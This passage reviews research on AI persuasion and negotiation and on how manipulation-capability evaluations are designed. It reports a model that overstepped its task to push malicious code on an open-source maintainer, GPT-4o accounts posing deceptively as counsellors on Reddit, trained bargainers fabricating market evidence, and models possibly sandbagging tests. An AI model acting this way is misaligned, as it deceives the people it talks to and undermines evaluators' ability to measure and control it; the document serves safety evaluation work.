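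Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that models are persuasive in experiments. Simon argues that this is the easy part and puts most weight on the difficulty of getting someone's attention, though changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, make a related criticism of the research. Most studies expose people to the persuader whether they want it or not, and leave out whether people consider political outreach by AI legitimate. Outside a study, someone who objects to it may never start the conversation.

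A persuader could show people a short message, as advertisers do, instead of having to engage them in conversation, but the message would be less persuasive. Simon reports that conversations in the largest UK experiments were 41 to 52 percent more effective than single messages, depending on the model, so switching to a message would lose about a third of the effect.

The cost of reaching people also offsets much of the saving from replacing human persuaders with AI. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters to take part, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. AI would then be only somewhat cheaper, even though the text it writes costs almost nothing.

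*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even when AI use is widespread, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce at scale.

### Voters before real elections

The best reply to the claim that experiments test only weakly held opinions is a 2025 study of voters by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, they randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to chatbots that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effects were larger in experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and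 Poland.

PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that preferences between presidential candidates are among people's firmest political opinions, and that the voters whose preferences shifted included strong partisans. So models can persuade people who start out committed to the other side.

The effect does seem smaller among people with firmer opinions, however. Simon puts the average effect of AI conversations on UK policy issues at around 10 points on a 100-point scale, more than twice the 3.9 points that Lin and colleagues found among likely Trump voters. The studies differ in country, models and length of conversation, so firmer opinions may not explain the whole difference. But it is consistent with persuaders having less effect on people with stronger views, and more exposure wouldn't remove that limit.

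The objection about attention still applies to Lin and colleagues' study, because they recruited their participants and assigned them to a chatbot. Studying a real election makes the opinions more realistic, but it doesn't mean that voters would have sought out these conversations. A shift of 3.9 points on a scale also doesn't mean that 3.9 percent of voters changed sides. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will probably still vote for Trump.

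### Influence that nobody notices

Another reply to Tadepalli is that successful covert influence would be hard to see. People who don't know they were influenced can't report it in a survey. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people rarely detected manipulative turns in a conversation, though they complied less after a warning. OpenAI's reports likewise cover only the operations it caught, and the ones it missed may have been more skilful or just smaller.

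One experiment suggests that models can be very persuasive outside the laboratory with a willing audience. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts written by GPT-4o on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. Linch (2026) reports in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that these accounts changed people's minds more often than about 98 percent of real users. In an internal OpenAI test, contractors had rated GPT-4o's arguments at only about the 78th percentile of human ones.

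The two percentiles measure different things, since the contractors judged the quality of arguments and the forum users said whether their minds had changed. The accounts also lied about who they were, with one posing as a trauma counsellor and another as a rape victim, which probably helped. Linch argues that this makes the test more realistic, because people who use AI for harmful persuasion will lie too. *How Far Did They Go?*, a study of the accounts' comments, notes that the experiment stopped after an ethical backlash. The evidence is unusual, but it counts against the idea that models persuade only paid participants. Unlike the recipients of a campaign's text messages, the forum's users wanted an argument.

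Linch nevertheless gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of real-world influence than to the experiments, and places current AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional in persuasive ability. This judgment depends on a broad definition of persuasion that includes capturing attention and building relationships. A chatbot that 98 percent of voters ignore is a poor persuader by that definition, but may be an excellent one by the narrower definition used in most experiments. People therefore disagree about whether AI is already superhuman at persuasion partly because they disagree about whether winning someone's attention counts as skill.

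Models may not always struggle to get people's attention. A contributor to the online discussion *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that future systems could influence most of what a person sees, as well as the person's allies, which would make the systems nearly impossible to avoid. This prediction is about access to people and doesn't require models to argue any better than they do now.

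A persuader with a narrow aim also needs far less reach than a political campaign. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a model that went beyond its permitted task during a cybersecurity challenge and tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The model needed to convince only this one person, whom it had found itself. The institute also lists reports of states using AI to create false identities for job applicants and of extremist groups using it to expand recruitment, but notes that such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

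Shoppers often give a chatbot the opportunity to persuade them. People who ask it to recommend a book, for example, have already raised the subject and are ready to act on the answer. The large effect that Salvi and colleagues found for covertly sponsored books is therefore more likely to hold in ordinary use than an equally large effect on a political opinion that few people bring up.

### An AI that bargains with hotels

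Evidence on negotiation also comes from live use. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to negotiate lower hotel prices for Fliggy, Alibaba's online travel agency. The model contacts hotel managers, often about several prices at once, and tries to get them to match competitors. For each price, it must track what the customer pays, what the hotel receives, what would be acceptable and what would be ideal. Unlike the business students who bargained with GPT-5 in PieArena's exercises, the managers have real revenue at stake and can end the call.

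Their training method, Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO), is a form of RL that combines three scores. The main one, *R*, comes from a reward model that learned from people's preferences between responses. An AI judge then scores things such as style and whether the model followed the sales procedure, and fixed rules check prices and forbidden wording. The method adds these last two scores together and limits the total, *E*, to between −100 and 100. The final reward is

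*R* + |*R*| × *E*/100.

For example, if *E* is 50, a response with *R* = 2 earns 3 and a response with *R* = −2 earns −1. If *E* is −50, the first response earns 1 and the second earns −3. The extra scores can therefore strengthen or weaken the main score but never reverse its sign.

Three experts first rated the model on 30 recorded conversations, giving it an average of 4.63 out of 5, compared with 3.43 before training. Zeng and colleagues then ran a live A/B test on 9,653 conversations, comparing the trained model with the company's existing dialogue system. A/B tests normally assign cases at random, but they don't specify whether they assigned calls or hotels. They measured how often the hotel responded after the agent first spoke, and what share of price requests ended in agreement.

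| | Older system | REPO model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel responded | 46.72% | 58.86% | +12.14 points |
| Price request agreed | 19.32% | 25.26% | +5.94 points |

Both gains are far too large to be due to chance, and Zeng and colleagues say the success rate of about 25 percent is comparable to that of human staff. The trained model can clearly do this job with real counterparts. But the test didn't compare it with the untrained model, so it doesn't measure how much of the training gain carried over to live use. None of the versions trained by other methods met the company's requirements for live use, so we also don't know whether the experts' ratings predict success on real calls.

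The results also do not measure how good the deals were. An agent could raise its success rate by settling for smaller price cuts, the same trade-off that Bergemann and colleagues saw in their models.

Most of the improvement in agreements seems to have come from getting more hotels to respond. Dividing agreements by responses gives 41.4 percent for the older system and 42.9 percent for the new one. With the new system's response rate but the older system's 41.4 percent, 24.3 percent of requests would have ended in agreement. That accounts for 5.0 points of the 5.94-point improvement. This calculation is rough because one call can include several price requests, and the extra hotels that responded may have been harder to convince than the rest.

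In this case, whether a hotel responded depended partly on how the agent opened the call, so the model created many of its own chances to bargain. To measure bargaining skill separately, the company could use one system to open every call and, once the hotel responded, randomly choose which system continued. Any difference in agreements would then come from what the two systems said after that point.

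## Is there one skill behind negotiation and persuasion, or several?

Negotiation and persuasion probably draw on several separate abilities, all of which tend to improve as models become generally more capable. Direct evidence is scarce, though, because most experiments study only negotiation or only persuasion.

If negotiation and persuasion both rest on one social skill, such as working out what people want and how they will react, then training a model in either should improve the other, and the same models should do best at both. If models instead apply general capability to social tasks, stronger models should do better at everything, but training on one social task shouldn't help with another any more than training on mathematics would. If the tasks draw on several separate abilities, training should carry over only between tasks that use the same ones, and some habits learned in one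 task may hurt performance in another.

The results from bargaining games are evidence against a single skill, since nearly all the transfer that Hua and colleagues found was between two games about price. General capability explains why one much stronger model tends to do best across tasks, but not why a trained model with 4 billion parameters can match far larger ones. But these results only compare one negotiation with another. It is easier to see what negotiation shares with persuasion by looking at one component at a time.

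### Reading the other party

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others want, believe and intend. Hua and colleagues tested two parts of it: inferring a counterpart's preferences and predicting its next move. They had GPT-5.2 play four of their games and write down what the counterpart seemed to value, its own move, and the reply it expected. They used SFT to train copies of their small model, some on the moves alone and some on the full reasoning.

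| Game | Untrained | Untrained, told to reason this way | SFT on moves | SFT on moves and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 |
| CaSiNo | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 |
| Craigslist | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 |
| Job Interview | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 |

Telling the untrained model to reason about its counterpart made it worse in every game, and more than halved its score in Job Interview. Training on the reasoning helped in every game. Compared with training on moves alone, it added 0.107 in Craigslist and an average of 0.025 in the other three games. Craigslist also leaves the least to infer about preferences, because every seller wants a higher price.

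The untrained model inferred preferences fairly well, with 62 percent accuracy, but predicted the next move correctly only about 54 percent of the time. Training on the reasoning raised accuracy on moves by about 30 points and accuracy on preferences to between 63 and 71 percent. Across the trained models, those that predicted moves better also bargained better, while accuracy on preferences had little relation to bargaining success.

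This suggests that anticipating a reply matters more than knowing what the other side wants, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The models were about equally accurate about preferences, so any correlation with that accuracy would have been hard to detect. Good bargaining may also make replies easier to predict, since a buyer who opens with an extremely low offer can be almost certain that the seller will refuse.

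*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that knowing preferences isn't enough, because it gave models that information directly. The study had copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Scores run from 0, the worst contract a party could get, to 1, its ideal. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

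| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is about three times its standard error. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but it is very unlikely that the seller gained substantially.

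In their private reasoning, the models usually identified the other side's priorities correctly and early. But sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different options, such as interiors or warranties, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model of car or the interior got almost nothing for it in the price, which differed by less than $1,000 on average. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

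These models could use knowledge of preferences to find better deals for the pair, but not to win a larger share for themselves. In a second set of negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues measured how far each deal was from the nearest contract that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. The average distance was 0.084 when neither side had the list and 0.053 when both did. Making the models state what they would give and what they wanted back before each offer brought no further improvement (0.058). The results were similar with DeepSeek-R1, another 2025 model. Newer models may be better at exploiting what they know.

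A model may also state a belief about its counterpart that has almost no influence on its actions. Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on CaSiNo, the camping game, to state its beliefs before acting. The model gave a probability for each of the six orders in which its counterpart could rank food, water and firewood.

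They graded these beliefs with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. A model that gives the right order 50 percent and each of the other five 10 percent scores (0.5² + 5 × 0.1²)/6 = 0.05. One that gives all six orders the same probability scores 0.139. The trained model averaged 0.114, so it had learned something about its counterparts, but not much.

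Cui and Lin then overwrote the model's stated belief before it chose a move. Substituting the true order changed the move in only 1.5 percent of turns, and substituting a false one changed it in 1.8 percent. They also compared 181 of the model's decisions with those of a simple planner that acted on the model's stated beliefs. Only 42 percent matched, and the share was the same whether the model's top guess was right or wrong. This kind of test would also help check Hua and colleagues' result, because if predicting the next move causes better bargaining, correcting the prediction should change what the model does.

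The ability to read a counterpart seems to carry over between similar games. When Cui and Lin applied their method to Deal-or-No-Deal without further training, it had a Brier score of 0.134 (lower is better). By the slightly different formula they used for this game, equal probabilities would have scored 0.167, and asking a model directly for its beliefs scored 0.319. A few examples from the new game improved the method's score to 0.117. But training on CaSiNo barely improved Hua and colleagues' model at Deal-or-No-Deal. The two studies used different models and methods, but together they suggest that a model can learn to read a new counterpart without learning to get a better deal from it.

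Persuasion seems to depend even less on reading the listener. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, o3 persuaded people well but failed to persuade a bot when it had to work out what the bot needed to know. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, information about the participant helped models much less than an instruction to use facts and evidence. A persuader can do well by presenting many good arguments without knowing which one will work, but a bargainer has less room to try many offers, because each one that gives away too much worsens the deal they can get.

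### Would a bargainer's tactics help a persuader?

If one skill underlies both bargaining and persuasion, the tactics a model learns from bargaining should also make it more persuasive. Hua and colleagues' transcripts show what those tactics were.

On Craigslist, the trained buyer opened much lower and took longer to come up to its target price. For an item listed at $275 with a target of $209, the average rates in the transcripts imply that the untrained model would open at about $212 and offer $239 by its fourth proposal, while the trained model would open at about $111 and reach $210. In one negotiation with these prices, the untrained model paid the full $275, while the trained one refused an offer of $250 and settled at $190.

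Persuasion has no exact equivalent of a low opening offer, because an opinion has no price. The closest tactic is to start with a very large request, which might work for a fundraiser. But one of the strategies that got people to sign petitions started with a small commitment and built up.

Refusing to concede is also less useful to a persuader. It works in bargaining because the other side loses something if the talks fail, whereas someone chatting about a policy loses nothing by leaving. Repeating a refusal also takes up a turn the model could have used for another argument, and much of AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it provides.

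The trained models became much better at hiding their limits. In Marketplace, 62 percent of the untrained buyer's opening messages revealed its budget or the most it would pay. After training, almost none did. A persuader has no reservation price to hide, but not revealing its aim could help it, because people are harder to persuade when they know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. A general habit of saying less would probably hurt it.

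Inventing evidence is the tactic most likely to help in both tasks. After SFT, the share of the Craigslist buyer's messages that mentioned market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7 to 29.6 percent. The game gives no information about other prices, so the model made up at least some of these references. GPT-4o was much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues restricted it to accurate arguments. A model that learns to bluff about prices might therefore become better at convincing people of false claims.

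RL strengthened other habits, and some would help a persuader more than others. In CaSiNo, the share of polite messages rose from 16 to 59 percent. In Job Interview, the share of messages containing phrases such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable" rose from 2 to 43 percent. Politeness could help in almost any conversation, but calling a position non-negotiable gives the listener no reason to adopt it.

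Hua and colleagues did not give their bargainers any persuasion tasks, so these are only predictions. They suggest that some habits learned in bargaining training would help with persuasion and others would get in the way.

### From selling insurance to selling holidays

One experiment tested a model trained for persuasion on a negotiation task. *PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to sell motor insurance, using 1,931 conversations that GPT-4o mostly wrote and people checked. Four helper models identify the customer's intent, mood and key terms, and suggest a persuasive strategy. The researchers used RL to train a selector that chooses which helpers to use at each turn, and SFT to train a separate model that writes the reply.

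The researchers then tested two of these systems on DEAL, a collection of conversations in which travellers haggle with an agent over the price of a holiday. This table shows the ratings that an AI judge gave the replies:

| Model and task | Untrained | SFT only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, insurance | 2.86 | 3.48 | 3.95 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, holidays | 2.41 | 2.64 | 2.79 |
| Phi-3 Mini, insurance | 2.79 | 3.39 | 3.86 |
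| Phi-3 Mini, holidays | 2.37 | 2.56 | 2.72 |

The gains on holidays are about a third as large as those on insurance. Kirti and colleagues report steady improvement from each stage to the next, but two measures of how closely Llama's replies resembled the reference replies were slightly lower with the full method than with SFT alone.

None of these scores measures negotiation results, such as whether a traveller would have bought the holiday or at what price. At each turn, the model wrote a reply to a fixed conversation, and the next turn continued from the original text whatever the model had written.

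The model's mistakes are more informative than its scores. When a traveller asked what facilities a beach resort had, the model offered "comprehensive coverage options" for the stay. Another traveller wanted to pay $18,000 for a wildlife tour priced at $19,000. The agent in the original conversation lowered the price to $18,600, whereas the model promised to find a solution within the traveller's budget and the right "coverage" but named no price. The model had learned to reassure customers, which is useful in both jobs, but not to make a counteroffer, which negotiation requires.

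Kirti and colleagues write that they wanted to know whether their method of choosing between helpers would still be useful in a new domain, not whether persuasion generalizes universally. Even on that narrower question, the evidence is modest, because they compared the full method with SFT on only two small models in the new domain and used human raters only in the insurance domain.

### Training on many social tasks at once

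A model could also learn a general social skill by practising in many kinds of situation. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Sotopia-RL*, using SOTOPIA, a collection of 90 role-playing scenarios that include persuasion, negotiation, collaboration and accommodating another person's wishes. Each character has a private goal, and an AI judge scores from 0 to 10 how well the character achieves it.

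Sotopia-RL first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-4o, then used RL that scored each message by averaging how much it helped achieve the goal, build the relationship and exchange knowledge. In the 14 hardest scenarios, RL raised the goal score from 6.76 to 7.81 when the partner was the imitation-trained model. With GPT-4o as the partner, the RL-trained model scored 7.17, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o in the same role. Targeted training can therefore make a small model score higher than a much larger one, which general capability alone wouldn't predict.

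Yu and colleagues report gains in all four types of task after training on a mixture of them. The gains could come from a single social skill or from four separate skills that each improved. Training on the persuasion scenarios alone and testing on the negotiation scenarios would distinguish the two explanations.

A comparison of different rewards provides slightly better evidence. Training only for better relationships raised the goal score to 7.24, about the same as training only for the goal (7.21), so the two could share an underlying skill. But training only for believability also raised the goal score, to 6.93, without making the characters more believable. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better conversation in general, or from a judge whose overall rating of a conversation raises its scores on every measure. The judge's scores call for some caution, because the trained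 model beat an earlier method by 0.97 points according to GPT-4o but by only 0.48 according to people.

The gain also depended on the partner. It was 1.48 points with GPT-4o but only 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model improved with all five partners, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that it hadn't learned tricks that worked on only one of them. That seems fair, but a broad social skill should help more evenly across partners.

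The training also made the model worse at keeping secrets. On a scale where 0 is best, its secrecy score across all the scenarios fell from −0.09 to −0.61. When Yu and colleagues gave the goal twice as much weight as the other two rewards, it fell to −1.31. RL had the opposite effect in Marketplace, where the buyer almost stopped revealing its limit, although both studies were meant to train social ability. This difference is much easier to explain if each model learned the habits that its own reward favoured than if both kinds of training improved a single skill.

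Practice at games that aren't about conversation might also build a general skill. The bargaining gains in *SPIRAL* don't establish this, because most of them could come from learning to follow rules.

### What human negotiators suggest

Human negotiators' skill is fairly stable from one opponent to the next. Elfenbein, Curhan and colleagues, in *Are Some Negotiators Better Than Others?* (2008), had people bargain with several partners and found that stable differences between individuals accounted for almost half of the variation in results. Few of the personality traits they measured predicted who did well. Because the type of exercise stayed the same, the study doesn't show whether skill carries over from haggling to a different task such as fundraising.

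People also often fail to apply what they have learned to a new negotiation. In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation* (1999), Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner gave management students two cases that illustrated the same strategy. Students who compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later negotiation as students who studied each case separately. Both groups had read about the strategy, but many of those who hadn't compared the cases didn't recognise when to use it.

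The nearest equivalent for a language model is to train it on several kinds of negotiation and test it on one it hasn't practised. Hua and colleagues came close to this when they distilled their specialists into one model and left CaSiNo out of the training. Practice on the other five games didn't help. The model's CaSiNo score fell from 0.502 to 0.478, a change not much larger than the noise. But the model had little room to improve on CaSiNo, so a game with more room would be a better test.

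## What can a dangerous-capability evaluation in one scenario show?

A test in one scenario can prove that a model can influence people there, but not that the model would be harmless in another scenario. Developers still rely on tests in a few scenarios to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards, so it matters what their rules require those tests to establish.

### What developers and regulators look for

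Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. In version 3.1, published in April, a model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts. It must also be reasonable to expect severe harm as a result, beyond what would happen without generative AI.

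A chat experiment addresses only part of this definition. It can measure how far beliefs and behaviour move in one context, but the scale of the harm also depends on how many people would have such a conversation. The framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts or define how large a change counts as substantial, so testers have to decide both. DeepMind calls the manipulation level exploratory and says it may change a lot.

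The framework uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a critical level. An alert threshold is meant to give warning before the model reaches that level. If a model crosses the threshold, DeepMind analyses the risk and draws up a response, which may include moving the threshold if the model still seems far from the critical level. If a model has reached no critical level, DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable, on the grounds that it should lack the necessary capabilities. That judgment depends heavily on the model's poor performance in tests. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

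Version 3.1 also added lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and misaligned AI, but not manipulation.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, including threat models and independent external testing. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has separate parts for cybersecurity and CBRN but none for manipulation.

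Other developers differ in whether they treat persuasion as a severe risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside CBRN and cybersecurity. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes persuasion and manipulation among five risks it evaluates. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework and said it would rely on usage rules and misuse investigations instead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set no threshold for persuasion because the company considered the capability too poorly understood.

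The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. The EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both texts define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, and that researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment. Their own experiments use small losses as a stand-in for that harm.

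| | Domains | Outcomes | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's framework | High-stakes contexts, not listed | Changed beliefs and behaviour that lead to severe harm | People who interact with the model |
| DeepMind's published experiments | Public policy, finance, health | Stated beliefs, commitments in principle, small sums of money | Crowd workers in the UK, the US and India |
| EU Code of Practice | Any | Distorted beliefs or behaviour | Large populations, or people who make high-stakes decisions |
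| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Any | Significant harm, actual or likely | Anyone, including people with particular vulnerabilities |

The experiments match the Code's concern with large populations fairly closely, but they are a poor guide to whether a model could manipulate a minister or a bank's head of security. Such people may be harder to persuade than a crowd worker, but a single decision by one of them could do far more damage.

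### Strong results and weak results

If an experiment finds that a model flips many more people's beliefs about an investment than a set of cards does, and the difference is too large to be chance, it shows that the model can flip such beliefs, at least with those people and that comparison. A later failure on health supplements wouldn't invalidate that finding.

A weak result can have many causes besides a weak model. The model may have few arguments available in that domain, as seems to have happened when Gemini argued about invented supplements. The control group's material may also be so persuasive that a dangerous model looks ordinary by comparison.

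Safeguards can also hide an ability. If a model argues its assigned side in 20 percent of conversations, moves people by 15 points when it does and has no effect otherwise, its average effect is 3 points. Someone who gets past the refusals might get the full 15. Costello and colleagues had this problem with GPT-5.2, which usually declined to promote conspiracy theories. Testers should report how often a model tried as well as how far it moved people.

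Poor prompting has a similar effect. GPT-4o mini's success in the negotiation tests of Pollo and colleagues depended heavily on the instructions. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by giving models extra computing power and software aids during tests. In a note on AI research capabilities in its framework, the company also warns that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. The warning applies at least as well to manipulation, because a political campaign could spend months refining its prompts by trying them on real voters.

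A model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose. The Gemini 4 Argon report has a separate part on this possibility for CBRN, but not for manipulation.

Finally, the test may have been too small. If the estimated effect is 1 point with a standard error of 2, the 95% confidence interval extends to almost 5 points. A weak result therefore rules out only effects above the top of its interval, and only for the model, prompt and people tested.

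The wording of a safety claim should reflect these limits. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* argues that an outside reader should be able to follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, and from there to the remaining risk. One experiment could support the claim that "in ten-minute chats about pensions, the model moved British crowd workers by less than 5 points", but the claim that "the model lacks dangerous powers of manipulation" needs many further steps.

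### When a narrow test exaggerates the danger

A strong result in one scenario can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The participants have agreed to talk, whereas covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use had almost no average effect in Kalla's eight-week field experiment. They may also have little to lose from changing their minds, as when readers switched from one free ebook to another. The effect may also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect on charitable giving but could no longer detect it months later.

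DeepMind's efficacy measure includes honest persuasion, so a model that became better at explaining evidence would score higher even if it never misled anyone. King describes the tests as simulated misuse. That is the right design for finding out what a malicious user could do, but it shows little about how the model behaves with other users.

Reporting the most alarming of several results exaggerates the danger too. Suppose a model has the same effect in every domain, and each test measures it with a standard error of 3 points. The largest of three results will on average be about 2.5 points too high, and the largest of ten about 4.6. The usual remedy is to repeat the most alarming test with new participants.

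If the repeat confirms the result, though, the developer shouldn't discount it because the average across domains is lower. A model that is persuasive about investments can help someone defraud investors even if it is unconvincing about vitamins. The average effect matters for accidental harm in everyday use, but the largest confirmed effect matters more for deliberate misuse, because the person misusing the model chooses the domain.

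### Predicting an untested domain

Results from several domains give a rough idea of what to expect in a new one. Statisticians express this as a prediction interval. If a developer has tested *k* domains, and the effects have a standard deviation *s*, then a 95 percent interval for the effect in one more domain is

mean ± *t*(*k* − 1) × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*).

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new domain's difference from the average, and the 1/*k* accounts for error in the average itself. The multiplier *t*(*k* − 1), which comes from Student's t-distribution, is large when *k* is small because a few domains give a poor estimate of how much domains vary.

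DeepMind's experiments can serve as an example. When the researchers explicitly told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, it flipped more beliefs than the cards did by 30 percentage points in finance, 18 in policy and 9 in health. The mean is 19 points. The three effects differ from it by 11, −1 and −10, so

*s* = √[(121 + 1 + 100)/2] = 10.5.

For three domains, *t*(2) is 4.30 and √(1 + 1/3) is 1.155, so the half-width is 4.97*s*, or 52 points. The interval for a fourth domain runs from −33 to 71. The nine experiments together are therefore compatible with Gemini doing far worse than a set of cards in the next domain, or flipping most of the beliefs that the cards leave unchanged.

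This table shows how the interval would narrow if a developer tested more domains and found the same mean and standard deviation:

| Domains tested | Half-width | Interval for a new domain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.97*s* | −33 to 71 |
| 5 | 3.04*s* | −13 to 51 |
| 10 | 2.37*s* | −6 to 44 |
| 20 | 2.14*s* | −4 to 42 |

Most of the narrowing in the interval comes from the first ten domains. After that it barely shrinks, because domains differ and testing more of them doesn't remove the difference. With two domains the half-width is 15.6*s*, here 164 points, which is wider than the whole range of possible effects. A single domain gives no estimate of *s*, so the formula can't produce an interval.

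A safety team might care only about how large the effect could be in a new domain. With three domains, the one-sided version of the formula gives 95 percent confidence that the effect there is below about 55 points. With ten, the limit falls to about 39.

The calculation treats the tested domains as a random sample of all domains, but DeepMind chose its three because they were high-stakes. It also assumes that effects follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, and three numbers are too few to confirm that. The effect in a domain where people are unusually easy to manipulate, perhaps romance fraud, could lie far outside the interval.

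The formula also leaves out sampling error within each domain. If about 500 people in each group could have flipped, each effect would have a standard error of about 3 points, which would account for roughly a tenth of the variance between the three effects. Differences between the sets of cards probably account for more. Both make domains look more different than they are, so the true interval may be somewhat narrower.

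Knowing *s* beforehand would help much more. If many earlier studies had shown that effects vary between domains with a standard deviation of 10.5, a developer could replace *t* with 1.96. Three domains would then give a half-width of 24 points instead of 52, and even one domain would give 29. King announced that DeepMind was releasing all the materials needed to run its human studies. If several developers used them in different domains and published every result, each could use the estimate of *s* from the others' results.

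### What better testing would cost

A developer can improve the evaluation inexpensively by spreading the same participants over more domains. Suppose it can recruit 10,000 people, split evenly between the model and a control group, and true effects vary between domains with a standard deviation of 10 points. With three domains, each group would have about 1,670 people, and the standard error of each effect would be at most about 1.7 points. With ten domains, each group would have 500 people and the maximum standard error would rise to about 3.2 points, but the prediction interval's half-width would fall from about 50 points to 25. The developer would have to write arguments, controls and behavioural tests for ten subjects instead of three.

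Developers also have to choose which domains to test. King treats the differences between DeepMind's results as support for testing specific high-stakes settings, and they are a good reason to test the settings where an attack seems most likely. But if results don't carry over between settings, a targeted test leaves every other setting unexamined, and the developer's list of threats may be wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to choose most domains by threat and a few at random from the subjects people bring to chatbots. The random ones would also make the prediction interval easier to defend.

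Effects on behaviour are often small, so detecting them can take far more participants than detecting changes in belief. DeepMind's definition requires both kinds of change, and the petition experiments found no sign that effects on opinions correlate with effects on actions. Gemini's effect on policy beliefs was a rise in flipped beliefs from 31 to 49 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of that size, a study needs about 110 people per group who start out on the other side. In the policy experiments, 12 percent of the control group donated, and Gemini's odds ratio of 1.25 would raise that to 14.6 percent. A study needs about 2,700 people per group to have the same chance of detecting that rise.

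If each participant costs $6, including the recruitment platform's fee, a ten-domain study of flipped beliefs would cost about $27,000, assuming half of the recruits start on the other side. A ten-domain study of donations would need about 55,000 people and cost $330,000. These figures exclude staff time. Even $330,000 is small compared with the cost of developing a leading model, so cost alone doesn't justify testing only a few domains before a major release. Cost is a better reason not to run a full human study on each of the dozens of versions a developer may produce in a year.

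An easier improvement is to test several models on the same tasks, including an older one that has already persuaded people in similar experiments. If the older model has its usual effect and the new one doesn't, the likely reason is the new model or its prompt. If both fail, the test is probably insensitive, and neither result is reassuring. Comparing a new model with its predecessor on a single task is less useful, because rankings can change with the task. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro swapped ranks depending on whether they argued for or against a conspiracy theory.

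Testers should also refine a prompt on one audience and measure the final result on another. One of the sellers that Tabacof and Joglekar trained made all of its gain against one buyer and none against another. A prompt refined on simulated users could likewise fail with people, or work better on them than the simulation suggested.

Retesting matters because a model's persuasive power can change after release. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a new version gets another full assessment if its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for safety. The company judges this from features such as the model's origin, size and general benchmark scores, and may run lighter versions of the early-warning tests.

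General benchmarks could easily miss a gain in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small Llama model much more persuasive by having a reward model choose its replies. The Llama model didn't change, so its benchmark scores wouldn't have either. Developers that publish a model's weights have more reason to worry, because anyone can then fine-tune the model or add such a system. These developers could make the same changes before release and test the result. Doing this well would be expensive, because training such a reward model takes a great many conversations with people.

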